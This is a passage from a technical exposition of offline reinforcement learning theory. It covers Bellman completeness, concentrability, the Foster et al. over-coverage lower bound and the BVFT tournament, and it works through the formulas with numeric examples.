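where the logarithm for the minimax method also includes the size of the helper class if that is separate. For the robot, a loss of 1 means ε = 0.1, and the expression is about 670 million. This is a hundred times the figure in the table, because their proof for the minimax method goes through the distance from f̂ to Q*. Bounding this distance by the Bellman error costs one factor of 1/(1−γ), and bounding the loss by the distance costs another.

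Xie and Jiang removed one of the two factors for the minimax method by applying the performance-difference lemma without estimating the distance to Q*. This divides the required sample size by 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

The same argument doesn't work for fitted Q-iteration, because the method makes f_k close to Tf_{k−1}, not to Tf_k. If successive functions keep changing, the last one can have a large Bellman error even though every regression succeeded. If the iteration converges, its limit also solves the minimax problem, so the better bound applies. But Scherrer and Lesner proved in 2012 that the quadratic dependence on 1/(1−γ) is tight for approximate value iteration in general. They also showed that the learner can avoid this dependence by outputting a policy that cycles through about 1/(1−γ) of the stationary policies from the iteration. With γ = 0.99,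 this means storing and running about a hundred policies, which Xie and Jiang suspect is why the idea never became common in practice.

If completeness fails slightly, the extra factor matters even with unlimited data. Suppose each regression has an unavoidable root-mean-square error of 0.01. With C = 40 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss of fitted Q-iteration is 2 × √40 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9)², or about 12.6, which is more than the largest possible return. For a function whose Bellman error is also 0.01, the performance-difference lemma limits the loss to about 1.3.

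### Faster rates and infinite classes

In the bounds so far, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Earlier analyses by Antos, Szepesvári and Munos and by Munos and Szepesvári had a rate of n^(−1/4), which requires ten thousand times as much data for the same reduction. Chen and Jiang obtained the faster rate for both methods with Bernstein's inequality, which helps because the variance of X shrinks along with its mean. An argument that uses only the range of X gives a mean squared Bellman error of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, and taking the square root gives n^(−1/4).

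Chen and Jiang's bound also includes a term with the slower rate when completeness holds only approximately. This term never dominates, because it is a geometric mean of the fast statistical term and the approximation error. However, Chen and Jiang assume finite classes, while the earlier results cover infinite ones.

Duan and colleagues extended the analysis of both methods to infinite classes by replacing log|F| with Rademacher complexity. Draw n inputs x_i and n random signs σ_i, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of F is

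E[ sup_{f∈F} (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

The Rademacher complexity of a function class measures how well the class can fit random noise. A class with only one function has complexity zero, while the complexity of a class that can match any pattern of signs does not shrink as the number of samples n grows. For linear functions of d features with suitably bounded parameters, the complexity is at most H·√(2d/n) when episodes have H steps and rewards are between 0 and 1.

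Using this directly gives a squared Bellman error of order 1/√n, so the loss has the slow rate again. Measuring the complexity only among functions close to the best fit recovers the fast rate, since a good regression rules out the others. The squared error is then of order log|F|/n for finite classes and d/n for linear ones, apart from factors of the horizon.

For linear functions that use only s of the d features, the error is of order s·log(d)/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, s·log d is about 92, so not knowing which features matter adds little error. This result assumes normally distributed features, and the bound weakens when small groups of features are nearly redundant.

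The local version for the minimax method also requires stronger coverage, since the data must cover what policies reach from the logged states as well as from the usual starting state. Duan and colleagues conjecture that bounds of this form need the extra condition. They also give a bound without that condition, based on the complexity of a combined class built from F, the helper class and the loss. For finite classes, this bound matches the rate of Chen and Jiang.

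All these bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) treats the undiscounted problem, where the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward per step. Its analysis of a modified fitted Q-iteration requires that multiplying any function in F by a number between 0 and 1 gives another function in F. It still assumes exact Bellman completeness.

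## Over-coverage: why realizability and concentrability together are not enough

Except when transitions are deterministic, every multi-step sample bound so far has needed completeness, or a class of models that provides it, in addition to realizability and concentrability. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and concentrability alone are not enough for any algorithm. Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved the conjecture two years later. Their main counterexample has a single real decision and a class of two functions. The difficulty comes from data about states that no policy can reach.

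### A conjecture that resisted the usual proofs

The conjecture is that there is a family of environments, with F the class of their optimal Q-functions, for which no algorithm can learn from a number of samples polynomial in C, log|F|, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε and 1/δ if it can access each state only through its value profile. The value profile of a state s is the list of values f(s,a) that the functions in F assign to it.

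The restriction is there because a lower bound must hold for every algorithm, including one designed for the family in question. Such an algorithm can treat the family as a list of m candidate models, and by Chen and Jiang's earlier result for model classes, the sample size it needs grows only with C·log m. Standard lower bounds use exponentially large families, such as the trees with one better leaf, which are hard only because C is also exponential. If C were small, a learner would succeed on any family of that size.

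Value profiles stop the learner from working with models, but they don't make a problem with few states hard. Because Q* is in F, two states with the same profile have the same Q*, so the learner can merge them, estimate a model of the merged states and plan in it. Chen and Jiang concluded that a counterexample would need ideas beyond the usual techniques.

Foster and colleagues avoid both obstacles by using a very large state space and a family of environments whose size is exponential in the number of states, S. The logarithm of the family's size is then of the same order as S, so the bound for candidate models is useless. Their theorem doesn't need value profiles, and it holds even for a learner that sees every state and knows the whole family.

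### The theorem

For every S ≥ 9 and every γ between 1/2 and 1, there are a family of environments with at most S states and two actions, a class F of two functions, and a data distribution μ such that:

- in every environment of the family, Q^π ∈ F for every policy π, and C ≤ 16;
- any algorithm that uses fewer than c·S^{1/3} samples has an expected loss of at least c'/(1−γ) in some environment of the family.

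The constants c and c' depend on neither S nor γ. Since no return exceeds 1/(1−γ), the loss is a fixed share of the largest possible return. Because S can be arbitrarily large while C, log|F| and the horizon stay fixed, no bound that depends only on those quantities can hold.

The first condition, all-policy realizability, is much stronger than the conjecture's assumption that Q* ∈ F. Together with concentrability, it is enough for approximate policy iteration when the learner can interact with the environment from starting points drawn from μ. The theorem therefore separates offline learning from learning with a simulator.

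### One decision and a hidden subset

Every environment in the family has the same start state, with a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a state W, which gives a reward of 3γ/8 at every step from then on. The risky action leads to one of N = S − 5 intermediate states. After this first choice, the two actions have identical effects.

The risky action leads with equal probability to each state in a subset of the intermediate states, which Foster and colleagues call the planted states. The learner doesn't know which states are planted. A planted state leads to a terminal state X with probability α and otherwise to a terminal state Y. An unplanted state leads to a terminal state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. Each step in X gives a reward of 1, and each step in Z gives α/β. Y, the start state and the intermediate states give no reward.

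Each environment is either low-value (α = 1/4) or high-value (α = 1/2). The values in the table are for γ = 0.9.

| | Low-value environments | High-value environments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted (θ) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X (α) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z (β) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z (α/β) | 1/3 | 1 |
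| Value of every intermediate state | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Value of the risky action at the start | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Value of the safe action at the start | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The safe action is best in low-value environments, and the risky action is best in high-value ones. Choosing the wrong action lowers the policy's value by γ²/(8(1−γ)), which is 1.01 here. So the learner's task reduces to determining which type of environment produced the logged data.

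Planted and unplanted states have the same value because the reward in Z offsets the difference in probabilities. A planted state is worth γ·α·1/(1−γ), and an unplanted state is worth γ·β·(α/β)/(1−γ), which is the same number. The Q-function therefore does not depend on which states are planted. With only 100 intermediate states, there are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50 planted states of a low-value environment, and all the resulting environments share one Q-function, f_low. The high-value environments share another, f_high.

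Because the actions matter only at the start, Q^π is also the same for every policy π. The class F = {f_low, f_high} therefore satisfies all-policy realizability throughout the family, and log|F| = log 2 ≈ 0.69 regardless of the number of states.

### A log that looks the same in both cases

The data distribution μ puts probability 1/8 on the start state, 1/2 on the intermediate states and 3/8 on W, X and Y. Within each group, it is uniform over states and actions. It gives no weight to Z.

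Concentrability holds with C ≤ 16. Each action in the start state has probability 1/16 under μ, and a policy can take it with probability at most 1, so the ratio of the two is at most 16. The same holds for each action in W, X and Y. Each pair of an intermediate state and an action has probability 1/(4N) under μ. At least N/4 states are planted, so a policy reaches any particular one of them with probability at most 4/N, and the ratio is again at most 16. Z needs no coverage, because only unplanted states lead to it and no policy reaches those.

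Now consider the logged transitions from intermediate states. Their starting points are uniform over all N states, planted or not, so the next states have these frequencies:

| Next state | Formula | Low-value | High-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | θα | 1/2 × 1/4 | 1/4 × 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Y | the rest | | | 1/2 |
| Z | (1−θ)β | 1/2 × 3/4 | 3/4 × 1/2 | 3/8 |

The two types have identical frequencies, and the logged rewards don't distinguish them either. The rewards at W, X and Y are the same in every environment. Many tuples end in Z, but none starts there, so the log doesn't contain the reward at Z.

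Both functions in F also fit these frequencies perfectly. With γ = 0.9, f_low assigns values of 10, 0 and 3.33 to X, Y and Z, so the average label for an intermediate state is 0.9 × (10/8 + 3 × 3.33/8) = 2.25, which equals f_low's value for that state. f_high assigns 10 to Z, so the average label is 0.9 × (10/8 + 30/8) = 4.5, which equals f_high's value. Fitted Q-iteration with unlimited data would therefore keep whichever function it started with, and that function is wrong in half of the cases.

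Foster and colleagues call this strong over-coverage, meaning that the data put substantial weight on states that no policy can reach. Xie and Jiang had already observed that such states can mislead particular algorithms. If the log contained only planted states, the share of transitions that lead to X would be α itself, and the learner could distinguish 1/4 from 1/2 with an error probability below 1% using about a hundred transitions. The transitions from unplanted states are irrelevant to any policy, but the learner can't discard them because it can't identify them.

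Concentrability permits this because it only bounds ν/μ from above. It requires enough data wherever policies go but does not limit how much data lies elsewhere.

### Only repeated states carry information

A single transition from an intermediate state reveals little about the type of environment, since its next state has the same distribution in both. Two transitions from the same state reveal more, because that state is either planted on both occasions or unplanted on both. The probabilities for such a pair, ignoring order, are:

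| Next states from two visits | Low-value | High-value |
|---|---|---|
| X and X | 1/32 | 2/32 |
| Y and Y | 10/32 | 8/32 |
| Z and Z | 9/32 | 6/32 |
| X and Y | 6/32 | 4/32 |
| Y and Z | 6/32 | 12/32 |
| X and Z | 0 | 0 |

For example, a pair with one Y and one Z is twice as likely in a high-value environment.

A state can also recur as the intermediate state reached in one logged tuple and the starting state of another. If the first tuple is for the risky action, that state must be planted, and the second tuple's transition leads to X with probability exactly α. A learner that collects about a hundred such matches can almost certainly identify the type.

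Matches are rare when there are many states. A log of n tuples contains about n/16 risky actions and n/2 transitions from intermediate states, so the expected number of matches is n²/(32N). With a trillion intermediate states and a million tuples, the expected number is about 0.03. Expecting a hundred matches requires about 57 million tuples. As in the birthday problem, the number of tuples this method needs grows with the square root of the number of states.

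### The proof that nothing else helps

To show that no cleverer method exists, Foster and colleagues average over the hidden subset. Let P_low be the distribution of the entire log when the environment is a random low-value one, and P_high the same for a random high-value one. The total variation distance TV between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Any rule for choosing the first action has an error probability under P_low and one under P_high, and the two add up to at least 1 − TV. Each error costs γ²/(8(1−γ)), so in some environment the expected loss is at least

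γ²/(16(1−γ)) · (1 − TV)

To bound TV, the proof compares both distributions with the log of a reference environment. There, the risky action leads uniformly to all N intermediate states, and each of them leads to X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. This is the environment one gets by merging all states that F can't tell apart. The comparison uses the χ²-divergence, which is the mean square of the density ratio minus 1. For the log of n tuples, it equals

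E[ ( 1 + a·( |I∩I'|/(θ²N) − 1 ) )^n ] − 1

where I and I' are two independent random subsets of size θN, and a is 3/8 for the low-value type and 7/48 for the high-value type. TV is at most half the sum of the square roots of the two divergences.

Two random subsets of this size share θ²N states on average, and an overlap of exactly that size would make the expression zero. The overlap differs from this average by a relative amount of order 1/√N. Foster and colleagues choose a threshold for the deviation, bound the probability of exceeding it, and assume the largest possible overlap in those cases. This gives TV ≤ 1/2 whenever n ≤ (S−5)^{1/3}/20. For a trillion intermediate states, the theorem covers logs of up to 500 tuples.

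The cube root comes from this way of bounding the average, and a different bound improves it to a square root. Since (1+x)^n ≤ e^{nx}, and the exponential moments of the overlap are no larger than those of a sum of independent coin flips, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation by exp(0.18·n²/N) for both types. With n = √N, this gives a TV of at most 0.445. For γ = 0.9, the expected loss is then at least 0.28 in some environment, compared with 0.51 for tossing a coin. So even a million tuples are not enough for a trillion states. The true requirement in this family is of order √S, since the method of matches attains it.

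The same birthday effect appears in the lower bound of Liu and colleagues, which also contains √S. Their function class also gives a large group of intermediate states the same value, and the learner must find one that appears both as the destination of a first action and as the start of another tuple.

### Assumptions that don't help

Several natural extra assumptions leave the problem as hard as before. A clear gap between the best action and the next best doesn't make learning easier, because the construction has a gap of γ²/(8(1−γ)) at the start, which is a constant share of the largest possible return for fixed γ. A short horizon doesn't help either, because the construction needs only three steps if the terminal states end the episode instead of repeating. Foster and colleagues describe this as, to their knowledge, the first impossibility result for offline learning with a constant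 horizon.

Evaluation alone is just as hard. The value of the safe action is known, so an accurate estimate of the risky action's value would be enough to choose between the two. To bring the loss below a small multiple of ε/(1−γ), the learner needs on the order of S^{1/3}/ε samples. The proof adds a start state from which the reward is always zero. This state occurs with probability 1 − ε in both the environment and the log, so only a fraction ε of the tuples are useful.

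The class is also linear in two features, f_low and f_high themselves. Earlier lower bounds for linear classes used weaker coverage conditions, so poor coverage could explain the failure in those cases, but here the data satisfy full concentrability.

The counterexample does need random transitions. If α and β were 0 or 1, transitions from intermediate states would be deterministic, and minimising the Bellman error would succeed with realizability alone.

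### Data that policies actually produce

One objection is that real logs don't contain unreachable states. Every entry in a hospital's records, for example, describes a real patient treated under some policy. A log of complete episodes from the environments above would contain only planted states, so the problem would disappear.

Foster and colleagues answer this with a second theorem, in which μ is a mixture of admissible distributions. For every S ≥ 9, every γ between 1/2 and 1 and every C ≥ 64, there is again a family with two actions and a class of two functions that satisfies all-policy realizability, with concentrability coefficient at most C. Any algorithm that uses fewer than

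c · min{ S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)} }

samples has an expected loss of at least a constant c' in some environment.

The second construction places L layers of intermediate states in front of Z to make Z very hard to reach. If it only made the unplanted states of the first construction reachable, policies would also reach Z with substantial probability. Concentrability would then require the log to cover Z, and a single reward from Z would be enough to identify the type of environment.

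Half of the time, the risky action leads directly to X or Y. Otherwise it leads to layer 1 with probability 1/2, to layer 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and to Z with the remaining probability 1/2^L. Within a layer, it is equally likely to reach every state, planted or not. Planted states lead to X or Y, as before. Unplanted states lead to Y or to a planted state of the next layer, and only the unplanted states of the last layer lead to Z.

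The logging policy chooses actions by flipping a fair coin, and the log contains tuples from the first two time steps in equal proportion. A tuple starts in Z with probability 1/(8·2^L). With 20 layers, that is about one tuple in 8.4 million.

As long as no tuple starts in Z, the learner cannot determine whether the reward in Z is 1/L or 1, which is the difference between the two types of environment. The last layer then resembles the original construction, so its value remains unknown. Without that value, the same problem arises in the layer before it, and so on back to the start state. This is the idea behind the formal proof, which treats all layers at once.

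Every state in the log is now reachable, so strong over-coverage is impossible. Weak over-coverage is still possible, where the data put too much weight on states that policies reach rarely, or only at some time steps. For example, a policy can reach every state in layer 3 at the first step after the start, but at the next step it can reach only the planted ones, by way of layer 2. The log mixes planted and unplanted states in the proportions of the earlier step, which hides how the planted ones behave. At least a fraction 1/(2L) of each layer is planted, so concentrating on the planted states raises the coverage ratio only by a factor of order L. C can therefore stay below 32L while the probability of seeing Z shrinks as 1/2^L.

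The bound is strong only when all three of its terms are large. At C = 64, the second term is 2² = 4, which makes the bound nearly trivial. With C = 640, γ = 0.95 and 10^30 states (100 bits are enough to index them), the second and third terms are both 2^20, and the bound is about a million samples up to the constant c. The theorem therefore excludes guarantees polynomial in C and the horizon, but not guarantees that are exponential in them and independent of S. The loss in this theorem is also a constant, whereas the loss in the first theorem grows with 1/(1−γ).

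Jia and colleagues object that even this log is somewhat unnatural, because it omits everything from the third step onwards. Tuples from the first two steps can give a finite C in a discounted problem, but not in fixed-length episodes with separate states for each step, where the log must cover every step. They therefore require tuples from all steps of a single logging policy. They prove that estimating a given policy's return can still require exponentially many samples in H, even though the coverage ratio for that policy is only of order H³. They also extend the result to complete trajectories.

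### What the lower bounds leave open

Neither theorem shows that completeness is necessary. Before anyone had proved a lower bound against realizability, Chen and Jiang pointed out that such a bound would show only that the learner needs some further condition, and that completeness is just one candidate.

Completeness fails in the first construction. With γ = 0.9, applying the Bellman operator of a high-value environment to f_low gives 4.5 on planted states and 1.5 on unplanted ones. The result therefore depends on the hidden subset, although neither Q-function does. A helper class that is complete for the whole family must contain a separate function for each possible subset, and the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to N. The sample bound for complete classes still holds, but it is now of order S.

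Stronger coverage would also solve the problem. Pushforward concentrability fails here because unplanted states lead to Z, to which μ gives no weight. If μ put even 1% of its weight on Z, a few hundred tuples would almost certainly include one that starts there, and its reward would settle the question. The log therefore contains too many unreachable states but omits Z, the only unreachable state that would be useful.

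Other kinds of data also help. An online learner could take the risky action in about a hundred episodes and count how often it reaches X. If the logged data consists of complete trajectories, the positive result of Tkachuk and colleagues applies to the two-feature class here.

Finally, the theorems concern how many samples the learner needs, not whether an unlimited log would be enough. With finitely many states and actions, concentrability ensures that every state-action pair a policy can reach has positive probability under μ. With an unlimited log, the learner could therefore determine the rewards and transition probabilities of all these pairs and compute an optimal policy. In the first construction, the learner would eventually see every intermediate state many times and could tell planted states from unplanted ones by whether they ever lead to X or to Z.

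## Stronger coverage in place of completeness: pairwise comparison and state aggregation

Realizability can be enough without completeness if the data satisfy a stronger coverage condition. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, Xie and Jiang (2021) gave the first algorithm that assumes only realizability of the function class. It builds on a type of class for which completeness isn't needed.

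### Why averaging within groups is safe

Divide the state-action pairs into groups, and let the class contain every function that is constant on each group. Such a class is piecewise constant. A least-squares fit in this class gives each group the average of its labels, so with unlimited data one round of fitted Q-iteration computes

(T_φ f)(s,a) = average of R(s̃,ã) + γ E[ max_a' f(s',a') ] over all pairs (s̃,ã) in the group of (s,a)

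where φ stands for the grouping, s' follows P(·|s̃,ã), and the average weights each pair by μ.

Suppose two functions differ by at most b at every state-action pair. Their labels then differ by at most γb, and so do the averages of their labels, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest one. T_φ therefore multiplies the largest difference between functions by at most γ, so applying it repeatedly converges to a single fixed point. Projection onto a linear class can enlarge the largest difference, which is why the estimates diverged in the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

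If Q* is constant on every group, it is the fixed point. The labels that Q* produces for a pair (s,a) have mean Q*(s,a), which is the same for every pair in the group, so averaging the labels over the group gives Q*(s,a) again. Realizability is therefore enough, provided that every group contains data.

The earlier three-state example of an incomplete class shows how the iteration recovers from a bad fit. Its group has two states with value 0.9, one that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and one that leads to a third state with value 1. If the iteration starts from f = 0 and both states are equally common in the log, the first round averages the labels 0.9 and 0 and gives the group a value of 0.45. This is wrong for both states, because Tf is not in the class. That round also gives the third state its correct value of 1, so in the second round both labels are 0.9 and the fit is exact.

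Xie and Jiang handle limited data by treating the random choice of a pair within its group as part of the label noise. The regression target is then each group's mean label, which the class can always represent. The regression bound therefore applies, with the number of groups replacing log|F| up to logarithmic factors.

T_φ is also the Bellman operator of a second decision process, the aggregated model. Each step of this model replaces the current state-action pair with a random pair from the same group, drawn in proportion to μ, and then produces the replacement's reward and next state. Q* is the optimal Q-function of both processes, but the same policy can visit very different states in each.

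### The tournament

Most useful classes, such as linear functions or neural networks, are not piecewise constant. A learner could round all values to a grid and group two state-action pairs only if every function in F gives them the same rounded value. The resulting class would contain Q* up to rounding, but with 40 grid values and a million functions, there could be 40^1,000,000 groups. With only two functions, there are at most 40² = 1,600.

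The Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) of Xie and Jiang therefore compares functions two at a time:

1. Round the values of every f in F to a grid of resolution ε_dct.
2. For each choice of f and f' from F, put two state-action pairs in the same group if the rounded f has the same value on both and the rounded f' does too.
3. Average the labels r + γ max_a' f(s',a') within each group. The score of f against f' is the root-mean-square difference over the log between f and these averages.
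4. Find the worst score of each f over all f', select the function f̂ whose worst score is smallest, and output its greedy policy.

The second function f' affects only the grouping. When f = Q*, every grouping can represent Q* up to rounding, so with enough data Q* scores close to zero against every f'. Any other f is compared with Q* at least once. The grouping for that comparison can represent both functions, and Q* is its only fixed point, so f gets a high score if it is far from Q*. Comparisons that don't involve Q* may give meaningless results, but they can only raise the worst scores of wrong functions.

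The clinic example shows such a meaningless result. Let the log contain all four state-action pairs equally often, and let F contain Q*, the constant 5 and the constant 10. With unlimited data and rounding to the nearest 0.25, the scores are:

| Function | Against Q* | Against 5 | Against 10 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| constant 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| constant 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

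Each of the two constants gives every pair the same value, so comparing them puts the whole log into one group. Half of the logged rewards are 1 and half are 0, so the average label of the constant 5 is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and its score is 0, the best possible. Comparing the constant 5 with Q* puts ill and well patients into different groups. The average labels are then 4.5 and 5.5, and the constant differs from each by 0.5. The learner therefore selects Q*, whereas minimising the squared difference from a function's own labels had favoured the constant 5 on the same log.

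Chen and Jiang's conjecture was still open when this algorithm appeared. Xie and Jiang pointed out that a counterexample would have to exist already for a class of two functions or a piecewise-constant class, because otherwise their tournament would extend the positive results to all classes. Foster and colleagues later found a counterexample with a class of two functions.

### The coverage condition

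The proof must turn a low score into a small distance from Q*. Let φ be the grouping from the comparison of f̂ with Q*, and ignore rounding. Since Q* = T_φ Q*,

f̂ − Q* = (f̂ − T_φ f̂) + (T_φ f̂ − T_φ Q*)

The score controls the first part under μ, and moving to another distribution ν multiplies the bound by the usual square root of a density ratio. The second part is at most γ times the error of f̂ at the next time step, so the argument repeats, as in fitted Q-iteration. Here, though, the next state comes from the aggregated model, so the data must cover what policies reach in that model, and the learner doesn't know in advance which grouping will matter.

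Pushforward concentrability guarantees this for every grouping at once. It requires constants C_A and C_S such that, for all states and actions,

μ(a|s) ≥ 1/C_A,  P(s'|s,a) ≤ C_S · μ(s'),  d_0(s) ≤ C_S · μ(s)

and its coefficient is C_pf = C_S·C_A. The transition probabilities of the aggregated model are averages of the original ones. If every P(s'|s,a) is at most C_S·μ(s'), then so is every average of them.

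For the robot that moves among ten rooms, C_pf is no larger than the earlier bound on C. The factor q(s'|z') cancels again, so the next image is at most ten times as likely as it is under μ. Since the four actions are equally likely under μ, C_pf ≤ 10 × 4 = 40. More generally, suppose each next state comes from one of d fixed distributions, and the current state-action pair only determines the probability of choosing each one. If the starting distribution is also a mixture of these d distributions, then setting μ to their average, with uniform actions, gives C_pf ≤ d|A|. The learner does not need to know the d distributions.

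C_pf can also be far larger than C. Suppose the state in the clinic example includes the patient's identity, there are a million patients, and each episode starts with a random one of them, who is ill. Suppose also that the log contains every combination of patient, condition and action equally often. C is still 4, because no policy can influence which patient arrives. But if a particular ill patient waits, the next state is the same ill patient with probability 1, and that state has probability 1 in 2 million under μ, so C_S is 2 million and C_pf is 4 million. Anything that varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one has this effect.

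The condition also applies to transitions from states that no policy can reach. A log of real episodes never contains such states, so C_pf may be infinite even if the log covers every policy well.

### The sample bound

With probability at least 1−δ, the tournament loses at most ε·V_max if F contains Q* and the log has on the order of

C_pf² · log(|F|/δ) / ( ε⁴ · (1−γ)⁸ )

samples, up to logarithmic factors. If F only comes within ε_F of Q* in the maximum norm, the bound on the loss grows by (4 + 8√C_pf)·ε_F/(1−γ)². This is a severe penalty. With C_pf = 40, γ = 0.9 and ε_F = 0.01, the extra term is about 55, although no return exceeds 10.

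The power ε⁻⁴ has two sources. A comparison can produce (V_max/ε_dct)² groups, and estimating that many averages to a root-mean-square error of ε_dct takes another factor of (V_max/ε_dct)², as is usual in regression, so the required sample size scales as (V_max/ε_dct)⁴. An error of ε_dct under μ can grow to a distance of √C_pf·ε_dct/(1−γ) from Q*, and acting greedily adds another factor of order 1/(1−γ). To keep the loss below ε·V_max, the resolution ε_dct must therefore be of order (1−γ)²·ε·V_max/√C_pf. Substituting this into (V_max/ε_dct)⁴ gives the powers of C_pf, ε and 1−γ in the bound.

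For the robot with a million functions, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 2.7 × 10^16, compared with 6.7 million for the minimax method, which needs completeness. The theorem's resolution is about 0.0001 here, so a comparison may involve 10^10 groups, as many as there are images. Learning about every image separately has a smaller bound, at most about 4 × 10^14. The tournament's bound does not grow with the number of states, so it is the smaller of the two only when there are more states than in this example.

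The method also requires a lot of computation, since a million functions require 10^12 comparisons. The computation is manageable with a handful of candidates, so the method also suits choosing among value functions that other algorithms have already trained.

### Why plain concentrability does not suffice here

Xie and Jiang show that C_pf can be larger than their method needs. Suppose there is only one action, every state leads back to itself, and μ equals the starting distribution, uniform over N states. Then C_pf = N. But drawing replacement states in proportion to μ leaves μ unchanged, so the state distribution in the aggregated model stays at μ under any grouping, and the ratio that the proof needs is 1.

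If each group contains at least a share m of the data, then 1/m can replace the density ratio in the proof, up to small errors, and the learner needs no concentrability assumption. In the clinic comparison between Q* and a constant, m is 1/4, the share of the smallest of the three groups.

However, replacing C_pf with C can make the tournament fail even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, γ = 0.9 and the start state has two actions, with values 1 and 1.9. An unreachable state U also has value 1. U gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second unreachable state V, whose value is 0. The log contains transitions from U but none from V. This does not affect C, because no policy reaches either state. F contains Q* and a wrong function that gives V a value of 10.

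The wrong function assigns 7 both to the first action in the start state and to U, so the tournament groups them. It gives a label of 1 for the first action and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for U. U appears twice as often in the log, so the average label is (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, which matches the function's value. Both functions therefore score 0, and the learner may select the wrong one, which prefers the worse action. The contraction argument doesn't help, because V's group has no data to determine its value. If the log contained no transitions from U either, the greedy policy would be correct, so over-coverage causes the failure here as well.

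In a second example, the log comes from a uniformly random policy and C is only 2. Even so, some policy in the aggregated model reaches certain states exponentially more often than they appear in the log. The proof therefore fails, but the example doesn't show that the problem is hard for other algorithms.

### The aggregated concentrability coefficient

Jia and colleagues proved that coverage in the aggregated model limits every algorithm for one version of the problem. They study the evaluation of a fixed deterministic policy π_e over episodes of H steps, where F contains Q^π_e and returns lie between −1 and 1. Groups now consist of states from the same time step. For a set I of groups at step h, let d̄_h(I) be the probability that π_e reaches I in the aggregated model. Let μ_h(I) be the probability that a tuple logged at step h has its state in I and the action that π_e would take. The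 aggregated concentrability coefficient is

C̄_ε = max d̄_h(I) / μ_h(I)

where the maximum runs over all steps h and all sets I with d̄_h(I) ≥ ε. The restriction leaves out sets that π_e reaches so rarely in the aggregated model that they hardly affect the estimate.

To prove their lower bound, they take any transition structure, data distribution and grouping for which π_e takes the same action throughout each group. They then construct a family of realizable problems with a two-function class and the same C up to a constant factor. Estimating the return of π_e to within order ε/H in this family takes at least order C̄_ε/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors.

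The construction replaces every state with a large block of observations, like the robot's images, so that observations almost never recur in the log. Each problem has two versions, with rewards of opposite sign in the set I where the ratio is largest. Each step has three additional states with rewards 1, −1 and 0. By adjusting the transitions into these states, Jia and colleagues give all states in a group the same value. They also make the log's transition frequencies between groups identical in the two versions.

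Values are equal within groups, so they are also the values in the aggregated model. The return of π_e therefore differs between the two versions by an amount proportional to d̄_h(I), even if π_e hardly ever visits I in the real process. Telling the versions apart requires logged rewards from I, which may be very rare. The planted-subset construction of Foster and colleagues is a special case.

The matching upper bound uses a variant of the tournament. The learner discards all tuples whose action differs from that of π_e, groups states step by step, and otherwise proceeds as before. On the order of

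C̄² · H⁶ · log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

samples are enough for an error of order ε, up to logarithmic factors, where C̄ is the largest aggregated coefficient over the groupings that pairs of functions in F produce (with threshold ε²/H² instead of ε). The bounds leave a gap between 1/ε and 1/ε⁴, but both are polynomial in the aggregated coefficient.

This coefficient never exceeds C_pf, so the result includes the earlier guarantee for evaluation. The coefficient is also at most (C_A)^H, the factor that appears in importance sampling, if the log comes from a single policy that takes the action of π_e with probability at least 1/C_A in every state. It can be smaller than C, for example when F gives all states of a step the same value, because it then depends only on the frequency of the right action.

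The learner still needs a function class that contains the value function, even when coverage is good. Jia and colleagues show that without one, evaluation from tuples can require arbitrarily many samples with only three steps, two actions and C_pf ≤ 8. With complete trajectories and C_pf ≤ 4, it can still require on the order of 2^H trajectories.

### When C is small and the aggregated coefficient is exponential

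Jia and colleagues give a simple process in which the two coefficients differ exponentially. Each step has three states:

| Action | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | to state 2 | to state 3 | stays |
| a_2 | stays with probability 1/2, else to state 3 | stays with probability 1/2, else to state 3 | stays |

Episodes start in state 3 with probability 1/2, in state 2 with probability 1/(2H), and otherwise in state 1. The policy π_e always takes a_1, while the logging policy takes a_1 with probability 1/H². The grouping puts states 1 and 2 together.

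In the real process, π_e is in state 3 from the third step on. Under any policy, the probability of still being in state 1 or 2 roughly halves with every step. The share of logged data in those states falls at the same rate, so the ratio between the two stays moderate and C ≤ 8H³.

In the aggregated model, π_e usually stays in the group from one step to the next. The logging policy almost always takes a_2, which doesn't change the proportion of state 1 to state 2, so the group consists mostly of state 1 at every step. Each replacement therefore probably puts the process back in state 1, from which a_1 leads to state 2, still in the group. The probability of remaining in the group is at least (H−1)/(H+2) per step. For H = 50, this bound is 0.94, and the probability that π_e is still in the group at the last step is at least 2.7%. The same probability for the logging policy is at most 1 in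 2^49. The aggregated coefficient is at least 2^(H−7) for small ε. With 50 steps, that is about 9 trillion, whereas C is at most a million.

This example and the general lower bound together prove the earlier result that evaluation can require exponentially many tuples, even if the tuples come from all steps of a single logging policy.

### From tuples to complete trajectories

Trajectories would make these particular problems easy. In the three-state process, two consecutive uses of a_1 always lead out of the group. A learner that sees three consecutive states can observe this, whereas a learner given separate tuples sees only that a single use of a_1 usually keeps the process in the group.

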